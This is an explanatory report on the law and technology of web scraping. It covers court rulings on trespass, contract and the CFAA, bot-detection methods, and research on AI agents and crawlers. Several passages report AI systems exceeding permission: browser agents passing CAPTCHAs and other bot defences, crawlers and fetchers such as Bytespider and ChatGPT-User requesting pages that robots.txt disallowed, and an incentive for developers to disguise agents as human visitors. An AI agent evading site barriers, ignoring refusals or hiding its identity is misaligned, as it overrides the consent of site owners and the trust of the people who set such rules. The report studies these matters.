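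X Corp., the owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, had terms that forbade scraping. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, also of the Northern District of California, dismissed its complaint against Bright Data. The trespass claim failed because X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers, which left room for a complaint with better evidence. Alsup rejected the contract claim on the more basic ground that it conflicted with federal copyright law, which overrides conflicting state law, including contract law. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Copyright law also leaves some copying free, such as copying facts. If X could use its terms to stop anyone from copying public posts, it would gain a power over those posts that Congress had not given it.

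Bidder's Edge had raised a similar objection to eBay's trespass claim, and Whyte rejected it because eBay was protecting its computers, not the listings. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another federal appeals court held that a software licence could restrict copying, because a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everybody. The main disagreement is whether that reasoning works for terms that a platform addresses to the whole public. Alsup thought it did not, but he was a trial judge, so his ruling did not bind other courts.

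### Anti-hacking law: letters, passwords and gates

The CFAA penalises anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a "protected computer". In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took "protected computer" to mean effectively any computer connected to the internet. A site's owner therefore mainly has to prove that the scraper accessed the site intentionally, lacked authorization, and obtained information. To sue under the statute, the owner must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

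The $5,000 threshold is low, but owners can still fail to meet it. Collins thought Ticketmaster would probably prove unauthorized access by RMG, yet refused to base the injunction on the CFAA because Ticketmaster had not quantified the harm. Facebook met the threshold against Power Ventures with the hours its staff had spent investigating and responding, because the CFAA's definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence. The same kind of expense had not counted in *Hamidi*, since trespass law protects the machine. The Ninth Circuit's later hiQ ruling described the harm required for a civil CFAA claim more narrowly, as technological harm such as corrupted files.

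Of the services in these cases, the one run by Power Ventures was the most like a browser agent. Users gave Power access to their accounts on several social networks, and it collected their contacts and showed them together on its website. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who brought in a hundred new friends. If a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on that user's Facebook profile, and in many cases messages then went to the user's friends.

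Facebook discovered the campaign on 1 December and wrote to Power the same day, telling it to stop. It also tried to persuade Power to join Facebook Connect, its programme for outside developers, which had its own terms. When Power resisted, Facebook blocked its IP address, and Power switched to others. The campaign lasted less than two months, and more than 60,000 emails went out through Facebook's system.

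In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA only after it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Before then, Judge Susan Graber wrote, Power could reasonably have believed that the users' consent was enough, as when someone lets a friend log on to their email, so it had at least arguable permission. After the letter, Power knew that Facebook had withdrawn permission, and every further visit was "without authorization". In emails, Power's executives had discussed both the prohibition and how to evade Facebook's blocks, which made their knowledge easy to prove.

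To explain why the users' consent was no longer enough, Graber imagined a person who borrows a friend's key to fetch jewellery from a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank throws the visitor out. The friend's permission still covers the jewellery, but the visitor also needs the bank's permission to enter the building. Similarly, Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers.

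The shotgun in Graber's analogy makes the bank's decision easy to accept, but her rule does not require a weapon, and Facebook did not have to prove that Power was dangerous. Under the same reasoning, a bank could turn away every customer's assistant, armed or not. Whether it should have that right is a question about competition as much as security, because a site that withdraws permission may be a rival of the service it excludes.

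Graber limited the rule by holding that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, because terms are often vague, few people know them and owners can change them without notice. Evading an IP block is not enough either, since a visitor may not notice the block or may think someone else at the same address caused it. Facebook won because it had sent an individual letter that clearly withdrew all permission. The Ninth Circuit did not decide what would happen if a site's terms automatically withdrew permission from anyone who broke them.

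Ticketmaster sued Prestige Entertainment, a broker that used automated programs to buy tickets in bulk. A federal court dismissed the CFAA claim in January 2018 because Ticketmaster's letter had not expressly revoked access, as the law firm Proskauer reports in *CFAA Unauthorized Access Web Scraping Claim Against Ticket Broker Dismissed*. Ticketmaster then amended its complaint. The court's later order, *Ticketmaster v. Prestige* (2018), quotes terms that by then specifically prohibited using "automated software" to search for, reserve or buy tickets. That prohibition applied to anyone using such software for those purposes, whereas Facebook had excluded a particular visitor.

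The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA's authorization wording in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for this purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access. Under what it called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. Someone who may enter does not commit the offence by entering for a bad reason.

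In a footnote, the *Van Buren* majority declined to decide whether only technical limits, such as passwords, count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again*, another law firm's commentary, points out that the case concerned the words "exceeds authorized access", while most scraping cases turn on "without authorization". The Court said only that the second phrase is aimed at outside hackers, who have no permission at all.

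hiQ gave the Ninth Circuit a chance to apply the idea to public pages. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in 2017 and tried to block it, much as Facebook had done to Power. hiQ sued first, and a trial judge ordered LinkedIn to let it back in. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court’s Van Buren Decision* traces what followed. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2021 and sent the case back, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result again.

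Judge Marsha Berzon sorted computers into those open to everyone, those that require authorization and have given it, and those that require authorization and have not given it. Only the last two groups have gates that can be up or down. A public web page has no gate, so the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "without authorization" does not apply to it. On that reasoning, a visitor who ignores a ban from a page open to everyone else has not broken in, and LinkedIn's letter could not withdraw a permission that hiQ had never needed. Power, by contrast, had used its customers' accounts to reach information behind a password.

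Unusually, the ruling prevented LinkedIn from using technical barriers against hiQ while the case continued. hiQ had argued that LinkedIn was unlawfully interfering with its contracts with its own customers. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judges' concern that selectively banning potential competitors from public data "may well be considered unfair competition". The judges also noted that the profiles belonged to LinkedIn's users. But as Proskauer stresses, hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" at this stage. The parties settled later that year, so no court gave a final answer.

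### The position in 2024

By the end of 2024, a site owner had the following prospects under each theory. The trespass entries reflect California law, and the CFAA entries reflect Ninth Circuit rulings. Other courts could differ.

| Theory | Public page | Page behind a login | Access after a cease-and-desist letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Succeeds only with actual or threatened harm to the server | Same | The letter shows lack of permission, but the owner still needs to show harm |
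| Contract | Uncertain: the visitor must have accepted the terms, or known them and kept visiting, and copyright law may displace the claim | Strongest against an account holder who clicked to accept | The letter helps prove that the visitor knew the terms, but is not itself a contract |
| CFAA | Probably no violation | Violation if nobody gave permission; a user's consent may be enough at first | Violation behind a login, even with a user's consent; probably none on a public page |

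The login therefore became the most important boundary. There, a site could require a password, which counts as a gate under the CFAA, and have every visitor click to accept its terms. Owners who wanted legal protection had a reason to move pages behind the login, though this would make the web less open. Anyone could still easily and lawfully copy a public page if they stayed logged out, did not strain the server, and complied with copyright law.

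A user's consent fits badly into this scheme. A customer who asks an agent to buy a shoe has a valid password, so the gate is up for the customer, but *Van Buren* does not settle whether it is also up for the customer's software. *Power Ventures* suggests that the shop can exclude the software's maker separately, but Power connected from its own computers and kept using Facebook after Facebook had excluded it. When a browser agent runs on the customer's computer, the customer, whom the shop has not excluded, is arguably the one accessing the site. Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* against Perplexity, the maker of such an agent, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished the case in 2026.

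Courts had also not settled whose contract an agent breaks. The customer has usually accepted the shop's terms, but the developer may not have. Graber remarked that Power had no direct relationship with Facebook and did not appear to be bound by any terms it could have breached. Collins treated RMG as bound by a site's terms because it must have visited the site while building its product. That reasoning would also bind many developers who test their agents on real shops, but a general-purpose agent can operate sites that its developer has never visited. The shop could then sue its own customer, which few shops would want to do, or argue that the developer had induced the customer to break the agreement.

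Trespass law raises the question of whether to count the load from each customer's agent separately or together. One agent adds almost nothing to a server's load, which is not enough under *Hamidi*, while a million customers' agents might slow the site badly. Whyte would have considered the combined effect, but the imitators he had in mind were rival companies, each crawling for its own business. If the agents are the customers' tools, each is a separate visitor that does no measurable harm, but if they are one company's service, that company is responsible for the whole load.

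Even a cease-and-desist letter, the site owner's best tool under *Power Ventures*, works only if there is someone to send it to. Facebook knew whom to write to on the day it discovered Power's campaign. When an agent does not identify itself, the owner has nobody to write to, and a person running freely available agent software at home may have no company behind them to receive the letter.

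## 2000 to 2026: detecting bots and evading detection

When a letter or a lawsuit doesn't work, a site's owner can still try to block a program. The site first has to recognise that the visitor is automated, or a "bot". Since about 2000, owners have tried one kind of clue after another, and bot operators have adapted to each.

### IP addresses and request rates

The simplest clue is the IP address. A site can count the requests from each address and slow down or block any that sends too many. It can also refuse addresses with a bad reputation, or those of data centres, where few people browse. These checks are easy for the site to run. But people in one office or university often share an address, so a bot using it can get honest visitors slowed down or blocked too. To avoid the checks, the bot's operator has to slow the bot down or spread its requests over more addresses, as Bidder's Edge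 did after eBay blocked it.

An IP address shows where a request came from, but it may be weak evidence of what sent it. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent three simple scraping programs to a test site behind Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode. All three got in, even though their user-agent strings named them. The researchers think this was because the requests came from a university's well-regarded addresses, while Bot Fight Mode acted only on traffic from known data centres.

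### CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that humans can pass and current programs cannot, as von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it in *CAPTCHA*. Four computer scientists coined the name in 2000, according to Wikipedia's *CAPTCHA*, and early versions asked visitors to copy distorted letters. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit even if a program defeated the test, because a program that reliably passed it would solve an open problem in AI.

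The definition covers only current programs, so a test stops being a CAPTCHA once programs can pass it. *Up to the Challenge*, an early news report, describes how Jitendra Malik and Greg Mori at Berkeley cracked Gimpy, the CAPTCHA that Yahoo used for registration. By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Sites switched to picture grids, sliding puzzle pieces and small games, and bot operators who could not automate a puzzle paid people to solve it.

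CAPTCHAs drive away customers. In one experiment by Searles and colleagues, between 18% and 45% of participants gave up after seeing the first puzzle, depending on their pay and on what they thought the task was. Those who thought they were creating accounts were 120% more likely to give up than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Solving time also rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds more than a 30-year-old.

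*Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA v2, worth $6.1 billion or more in unpaid wages. That is just under six seconds and about 1.2 cents per session. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial solving services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles, or at most half a cent each. The figures come from different years and cover different puzzles, but they suggest that a CAPTCHA may cost an honest visitor more than it costs a bot's operator.

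### Browser fingerprints and behavioural scores

A browser reveals details about itself and its computer, such as the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. A script on the page can combine these into a browser fingerprint. The site then looks for combinations that are rare among real visitors, or for contradictions like the one in Willison's log, where one request named both a Mac and Linux. Before the page loads, the visiting program also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, as part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. This list varies between programs, so it gives the site another clue.

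A site that uses fingerprints has to maintain a catalogue of them or pay a company that does. Honest visitors lose some privacy, because the same details can identify a person across visits without cookies. Those with unusual browsers may also look suspicious. To evade detection, the bot's operator has to run a full browser whose details are consistent with each other, which takes far more computing power than fetching text.

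Behavioural scoring also uses what visitors do on the page, including how they move the pointer and scroll. reCAPTCHA v3 combines signals from the visitor's behaviour and browser into a score between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle. The site's operator decides how to use the score, and the default threshold for letting a visitor through is 0.5. Ousat and colleagues found one of four major detection services on 35,786 sites, of which 67% used reCAPTCHA v3 and 25% used v2. They examined only landing pages, but sites often put CAPTCHAs on login or checkout pages.

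Most honest visitors don't notice scoring, which makes it attractive to shops that lose sales to puzzles. But the service observes everyone, and a customer with a low score may never learn why the checkout failed. The site has to choose a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more bots but also more customers. The bot's operator has to make a whole session look human instead of getting past one puzzle.

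### Proof-of-work and decoy pages

Proof-of-work makes every visitor's computer do a small calculation, whether the visitor is a person or a program. Anubis, an open-source tool, has the browser compute SHA-256 hashes, short codes that are easy to calculate from a piece of data but impossible to predict. In a typical scheme, the browser has to find an input whose hash starts with a certain number of zeros. For four zeros in hexadecimal notation, which has 16 digits, this takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The server needs only one calculation to check the answer.

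The site therefore does almost no work itself, but it loses visitors whose browsers do not run scripts. A person who opens a few pages waits briefly, perhaps longer on an old phone, while the computation adds up for a crawler that opens millions of pages. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Anubis stopped all three simple scrapers but none of the programs that operated a real browser. An agent that buys one pair of shoes does no more of this computation than a human customer.

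Decoy pages are meant to waste a bot's resources, but the site needs another method to detect the bot first. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends suspected bots to AI-generated pages that use up their time and computing power. Somebody has to generate and serve these pages, and honest visitors suffer only if the detector mistakes them for bots.

### Why browser agents are harder to detect

All the methods except proof-of-work rely on differences between bots and people's browsers, and browser agents remove many of these differences. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that many agents use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and send an ordinary user-agent string. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, its requests also come from a home IP address, with that computer's real fingerprint and often the customer's cookies. A single purchase involves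 too few requests to exceed a rate limit. The agent's language model can also solve many of the puzzles, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls existing defences "merely speed bumps" for such agents.

Better detection also cannot determine which bots a site owner would welcome. Owners have long decided whom to admit by checking whether a visitor is human, which worked fairly well while few customers used programs to buy things. Now a customer may send an agent to book a train ticket, and Fayolle and colleagues point out that some owners will want to admit that agent while keeping other bots out.

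### Two studies of agents' fingerprints

Two studies from June 2026 tested whether a site could still recognise agents. In one, Fayolle and colleagues built ten versions of a test site. One version had no protection, and seven used a single defence each: robots.txt, a filter on user-agent strings, reCAPTCHA v3, a Prosopo CAPTCHA, Anubis, or one of two Cloudflare set-ups. The last two versions combined several of these. Each page had a live clock and a form, and a program succeeded if it submitted the form with a code from the page.

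The researchers tested six agents. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on local computers, ChatGPT agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and Browser Use ran in both places. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past all nine defences, although Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested. The Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped most of the other agents. Modes meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to detect, because the altered details contradicted each other.

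Every agent got past at least some of the defences, but Fayolle and colleagues could tell nearly all of them apart by their fingerprints. They trained a statistical classifier on 80% of 1,370 visits and used it to predict whether a person or a particular program had made each of the rest. Cloud agents were easier to recognise because they ran in uniform environments. The TLS details alone identified every ChatGPT agent visit, whereas local agents often had the same TLS details as a person's browser.

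*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers on a single seven-page site. One page showed a button only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and another showed a confirmation after a delay. The study ran AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 30 times each. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

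| Clues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | 59.6% | no separate result |
| Timing of requests | not used | 85.7% |
| TLS details | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | part of browser fingerprint | 82.0% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% | not used |
| Behaviour on the page | not used | 100% |
| All clues together | 99.3% | 100% |

In the second study, the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents had almost identical TLS details and HTTP headers, but they differed in how they moved the pointer and typed. Such behavioural clues take time to collect. After three requests, the combined score on a related measure of accuracy was above 60%, so a site that decided that early would still make many mistakes.

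Both classifiers had an easier task than a real site would. They chose from a short list of programs they had already seen, which would not include a new agent. The human visits in the first study came from the researchers' own two Linux computers. In the second, all 30 people used a researcher's laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the laptop. Kang and colleagues removed clues that could identify a particular machine and still got 100% with all the remaining clues together. But the three companies' agents ran in headless Chrome, which has no visible window and identifies itself in its requests. An agent in a customer's normal browser would be harder to spot. The study also did not test agents deliberately made to imitate people.

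FP-Agent, published a month earlier, shows how much detection can depend on the task. Wang and colleagues recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Agents jumped straight to the places they clicked, while people moved the pointer across the page. Using only behavioural clues like this, the classifier scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. On a task it had not seen in training, its score fell as low as 0.63. Adding browser fingerprints kept the score at 0.93 or higher.

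When most visitors are people, a detector with a small error rate can still flag many of them. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and its detector correctly classifies 99.3% of each group. It will flag 993 agents and 693 people, so about four in ten flagged visitors will be people.

### The penalty for declaring an agent

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's two free controls for AI bots and let the seven agents try the same tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots and was probably recognised because it identified itself. The other six finished their tasks, including ChatGPT agent, which can sign its requests, so identifying an agent does not always lead to a block. The test predates Cloudflare's separate Agent category, introduced in July 2026.

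*GET IN, DECIDE, PROVE* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on how sites treat automated visitors that identify themselves. The researchers work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. On 30 September 2026 they tried to read the home pages of 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. They used a simple program and a headless browser, both with a user-agent string that named the probe and linked to the company. Both obeyed robots.txt, and neither tried to get past any barrier.

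Both programs could read the home page at 391 sites, and neither could at 105, or 18.9%. The share of sites that neither could read ranged by sector from about 8% for sports venues and for hotels to 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though the travel group had only 35 sites. Some of the 105 failures were timeouts or other technical problems. At 76 sites, both programs received a challenge, a block or an error code.

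Only four of the sites disallowed the probes in robots.txt, while 119 challenged or refused at least one of them. At 63 sites the server refused requests for robots.txt, which under RFC 9309 leaves a crawler free to visit everything. Twelve of the sites that neither program could read had published llms.txt, a file meant to help language models use a site. Their owners may not have known that their bot protection was blocking the visitors they had prepared for.

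This gives developers an incentive not to declare their agents. A customer whose agent cannot open a shop's website will blame the agent, and an ordinary Chrome user-agent string might avoid the problem. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler in a similar way, which Perplexity disputes. If developers disguise their agents, site owners can no longer set rules for a particular agent or contact its operator. Default blocking by network companies could strengthen the incentive, while signed requests could weaken it if sites admit agents whose identity they can verify.

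The researchers sent no undeclared requests for comparison, so the census does not measure how undeclared agents fare. The sites that refused the probes might have refused any automated program, or any visitor from the one network in Ontario that the researchers used. They might also have admitted a signed or registered agent, but the probes were neither signed nor registered. Results from home pages are weak evidence about checkouts, where defences are often different.

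A smaller test by the same group comes closer to a comparison. Three of four large merchants refused the declared programs at the pages with their offers. An AI assistant then opened all three sites in a person's ordinary browser, while that person was present and approved each step. The browser did not announce the assistant, but it also ran on a personal device and differed from the declared programs in other ways. The result is consistent with sites penalising honest declaration, but it does not show that the declaration caused the refusals.

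### The price of entry

Technical barriers mostly change how much a visit costs. Fayolle and colleagues note that agents are more expensive to run than scrapers because they need an advanced model and a full browser, though they expect this difference to shrink. A small cost per page matters to someone who wants to copy a million pages for almost nothing, but much less to a customer buying one pair of shoes or a ticket broker who expects a profit on every seat. Barriers therefore favour visitors who have a lot to gain from entry, whether or not the site's owner wants them.

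Detection also doesn't establish who is entitled to use a site. A fingerprint or signature may identify the agent placing an order, but not what the customer or the shop has permitted. A CAPTCHA can block a disabled customer's assistant and admit a scraper that pays half a cent to have it solved.

The barriers also need constant maintenance. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during their four-month study, and two versions of Firefox had different TLS details. A site with an old catalogue of fingerprints may miss new agents and flag people who have updated their browsers as suspicious. Most shops cannot do this work themselves, so they buy it from specialists, and a few specialists may end up deciding which visitors many shops admit. In the merchant census, the researchers identified the bot-management service at 91 of the 119 sites that challenged or refused a probe, and one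 service accounted for 61 of those 91.

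## 2023 to 2026: how far AI crawlers and assistants obey robots.txt

### Fewer readers in return

Generative AI has weakened the exchange in which site owners let search engines crawl their pages and got readers in return. A crawler that collects training data sends no readers back. An assistant that answers a question from a page may link to it, but the user has less reason to follow the link.

Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of visits the company refers to sites. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects the results. In mid-2026, Google's crawlers requested about five pages for each visit, Perplexity's about 190 and OpenAI's several hundred. Anthropic had the highest ratio, although it fell from 286,000 pages per visit in January 2025 to below 2,000 in July 2026. These figures may overstate the imbalance between crawling and referrals, because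 visits from a company's app often arrive with no record of their source.

AI answers may also reduce the visits that websites get from ordinary search. The Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by American adults in March 2025. Chowdhury reports that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of cases. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need a short answer, so the comparison does not prove that the summaries caused the difference.

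### New rules for new crawlers

OpenAI documented GPTBot, its training crawler, in August 2023 and explained how site owners could block it in robots.txt. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November. Site owners did not choose every rule themselves, since platforms such as Squarespace appear to add AI crawlers to their customers' files automatically.

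In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files of 558 popular domains from January 2023 to April 2025. Sites that added GPTBot did so a median of 27 days after OpenAI announced it. Sites that added "anthropic-ai", a name Anthropic had not documented, did so a median of 209 days after it first appeared in a public list of crawlers. Site owners who block crawlers by name can't block an unannounced crawler until they learn its name.

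The refusals soon affected the supply of training data. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), which Chowdhury summarises, Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains behind three large training collections. In April 2023, robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers' access to hardly any of the text. A year later, they restricted access to more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45% of one collection, C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

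Later counts differ widely, mostly because they cover different sites and different rules. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) looked at sites that had stayed popular for two years. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) quotes the newest count, from a Cloudflare scan on 5 October 2026.

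| Date | Sites or files | Rule counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 582,281 files from the top million domains | Names at least one of 18 bots linked to language models | 7.4% | Cui and colleagues |
| October 2024 | 2,551 of the most popular sites | Fully disallows at least one AI crawler | 12–14% | Liu and colleagues |
| October 2024 | 37,904 other popular sites | Same | 8–10% | Liu and colleagues |
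| May 2025 | Reputable news sites | Same | Nearly 60% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| July 2025 | The top 1,000 sites | Has rules for GPTBot | Almost 21% | Calvano |
| October 2026 | 4,261 files | Disallows GPTBot | 12.8% | SEOmator |

The share of news sites that refused at least one AI crawler was 23% in September 2023 and more than doubled in under two years. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites refused one. A crawler that obeys robots.txt will therefore lose access to a larger share of reliable news sites than of misinformation sites, which is a problem for anyone who wants both compliant crawlers and accurate models.

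Some site owners choose to allow AI crawlers. By October 2024, Liu and colleagues had found 484 sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that rules allowing GPTBot tripled in a year. Owners are also more willing to allow search crawlers than training crawlers. In the October 2026 scan, 316 files allowed OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and 279 disallowed it. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

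A missing robots.txt rule is poor evidence that the owner consents. Cui and colleagues found 98 sites whose written policies forbade AI training. Only 43 fully disallowed GPTBot, and 18 left their whole site open to every AI crawler in the study. Another 1,583 domains blocked GPTBot but fully allowed CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a dataset many AI developers train on. The owners of weather.com wrote "Disallow: *" for GPTBot where they needed "Disallow: /", and a common parser treats their version as permission to crawl everything.

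Many people cannot write a robots.txt rule. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of the file. Most services that host artists' websites do not let customers edit it. Squarespace offers a single button to disallow AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists' sites hosted there had it switched on.

### How to calculate compliance

A server's log shows which pages a crawler requested after the site's owner refused it. The crawler's compliance ratio is the share of its requests that followed the rules.

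A crawler can have a high compliance ratio without ever opening robots.txt. Suppose the shoe shop disallows /reviews/ for all crawlers, and a crawler that never opens the file makes 200 requests, 20 of them for reviews. Its compliance ratio is (200 − 20) / 200, or 0.9. If the shop then disallows the whole site and the crawler makes the same requests, all 200 break the rule and the ratio falls to 0.

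A researcher can avoid this mistake by checking what the crawler did before the rule existed. If reviews made up 10% of its requests both before and after the rule, the rule had no effect. If they fell from 10% to nothing, the crawler probably obeyed.

The same arithmetic makes trends over time harder to interpret. If sites disallow more of their pages each year, a crawler that never changes its behaviour will violate robots.txt more often each year.

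Kim and colleagues tested bots in 2025 by giving real websites successively stricter robots.txt files, and found that bots obeyed the stricter rules less. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe the result for AI bots as moderate compliance, with some of the violations due to spoofing, in which one program uses another's name. Without a baseline for each result, some of a decline like this can be arithmetic, because a bot that ignores robots.txt will break a stricter rule more often. Operators also have more to lose by obeying a stricter rule, since a crawler that slows down on request still gets its pages eventually, while one that obeys a full refusal gets none.

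### Crawlers that came without an invitation

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and linked to them from pages they controlled. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other disallowed each AI crawler by name. They then monitored which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' site. Seven obeyed its robots.txt file: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages in response to users' requests, visited once without reading the file, even though the researchers had not asked ChatGPT anything.

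This is the best evidence that the crawlers of most large AI companies obey a full refusal. Kim and colleagues got a less favourable result, but they watched the bots that visit real websites, while Liu and colleagues assessed nine named AI crawlers individually. Liu's two test sites were small and had little worth collecting, only basic text and a few images, so the test did not show how the crawlers would treat a valuable archive. The researchers checked IP addresses to make sure that nobody was impersonating the crawlers, but a crawler that a company ran under a false name would not have appeared in the results.

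A site owner who wants to keep pages out of Google's AI training but in its search results can disallow "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. No crawler has that name, so Googlebot fetches the pages as usual, and Google is supposed to leave them out of training later. Apple offers "Applebot-Extended" on the same terms. The owner has no way to check whether either company complies, because the server logs look the same either way.

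Cui and colleagues tried to check compliance by testing the models themselves. They took sentences from sites that disallowed the main AI crawlers, gave a model one sentence at a time and asked it for the next. Out of 1,796 test sentences, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the actual next sentence for 112 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 95.

These matches are weak evidence of whether the companies obeyed robots.txt. All the sentences dated from before 10 May 2023, while OpenAI announced GPTBot in August of that year and Google announced Google-Extended in September. The companies could have copied the pages before any owner had a chance to refuse. The researchers also told these models which words the next sentence had to contain, which makes a close match much easier. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could have obtained the text from a data broker or through a licence.

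### Two different results for ChatGPT

User-triggered fetchers are easier to test, because a researcher can ask an assistant to open a page and then check the site's log. In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit their two sites. Both assistants' fetchers requested robots.txt, which disallowed them, and did not fetch any pages.

On 28 March 2025 Cui and colleagues got the opposite result. Their robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory, and they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. According to the log, ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page.

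The tests used the same fetcher and the same definition of a violation, but they took place four months apart and used different rules. OpenAI may have changed the software in the meantime, or the fetcher may have checked only whether a site had blocked it completely. Each result also depends on very few requests, so an ordinary fault could explain either one.

Cui and colleagues had another reason to doubt that ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt. In May 2024 they asked it for current prices and rankings from five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon and Rotten Tomatoes. It answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site, and they concluded that it had read the sites. But prices and film ratings often appear elsewhere, and nobody can tell where the answers came from without the sites' logs.

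Smaller operators obeyed robots.txt much less often. ChatGPT's store offers apps from outside developers, and some of these apps fetch web pages with their own crawlers. Liu and colleagues identified 23 such crawlers. Twenty never opened robots.txt, one usually didn't, one tried to but had a bug, and only one read the file and obeyed it. These operators have few of the reasons to comply that search engines had, because site owners are unlikely to have heard of them and they send sites no noticeable traffic.

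### Does a user's request make a fetcher a browser?

At the time of these tests, OpenAI's documentation said site owners could use robots.txt to opt out of ChatGPT-User. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed this language on 9 December 2025. The company now claims an exemption for pages a user asked for. The behaviour Cui and colleagues recorded in March 2025 therefore broke OpenAI's stated policy at the time, but would not have broken it a year later.

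Perplexity and Google also treat fetchers that act on a user's request as exempt from robots.txt. Perplexity applies the exemption to Perplexity-User, and Google extended it in March 2026 to Google-Agent, the fetcher behind its browser agents. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude-User obeys the file, as do its training and search crawlers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all say that their crawlers that run on their own schedule obey it.

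The argument for the exemption is that an assistant is like a browser. If someone could open a page in Chrome, it seems arbitrary to refuse it to them because an assistant fetched it. The person also decides when the request happens, and a single question need not put much load on a server.

TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) gives the publishers' reply. TollBit sells publishers tools to monitor AI visitors and charge them for access, so it has a stake in the argument. It gives the example of an agent that visits 50 review sites when a user asks for the best laptop deal. A person would probably have opened a handful. TollBit calls this "crawling with extra steps", and expects the line between user-triggered and autonomous requests to blur further as agents carry out longer chains of tasks with less supervision. Koster had a similar worry in 1995 about robots that ordinary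 users could run from their own browsers.

Publishers also object that they get almost nothing back. In TollBit's data, the click-through rate from AI services fell from 0.8% to 0.27% during 2025.

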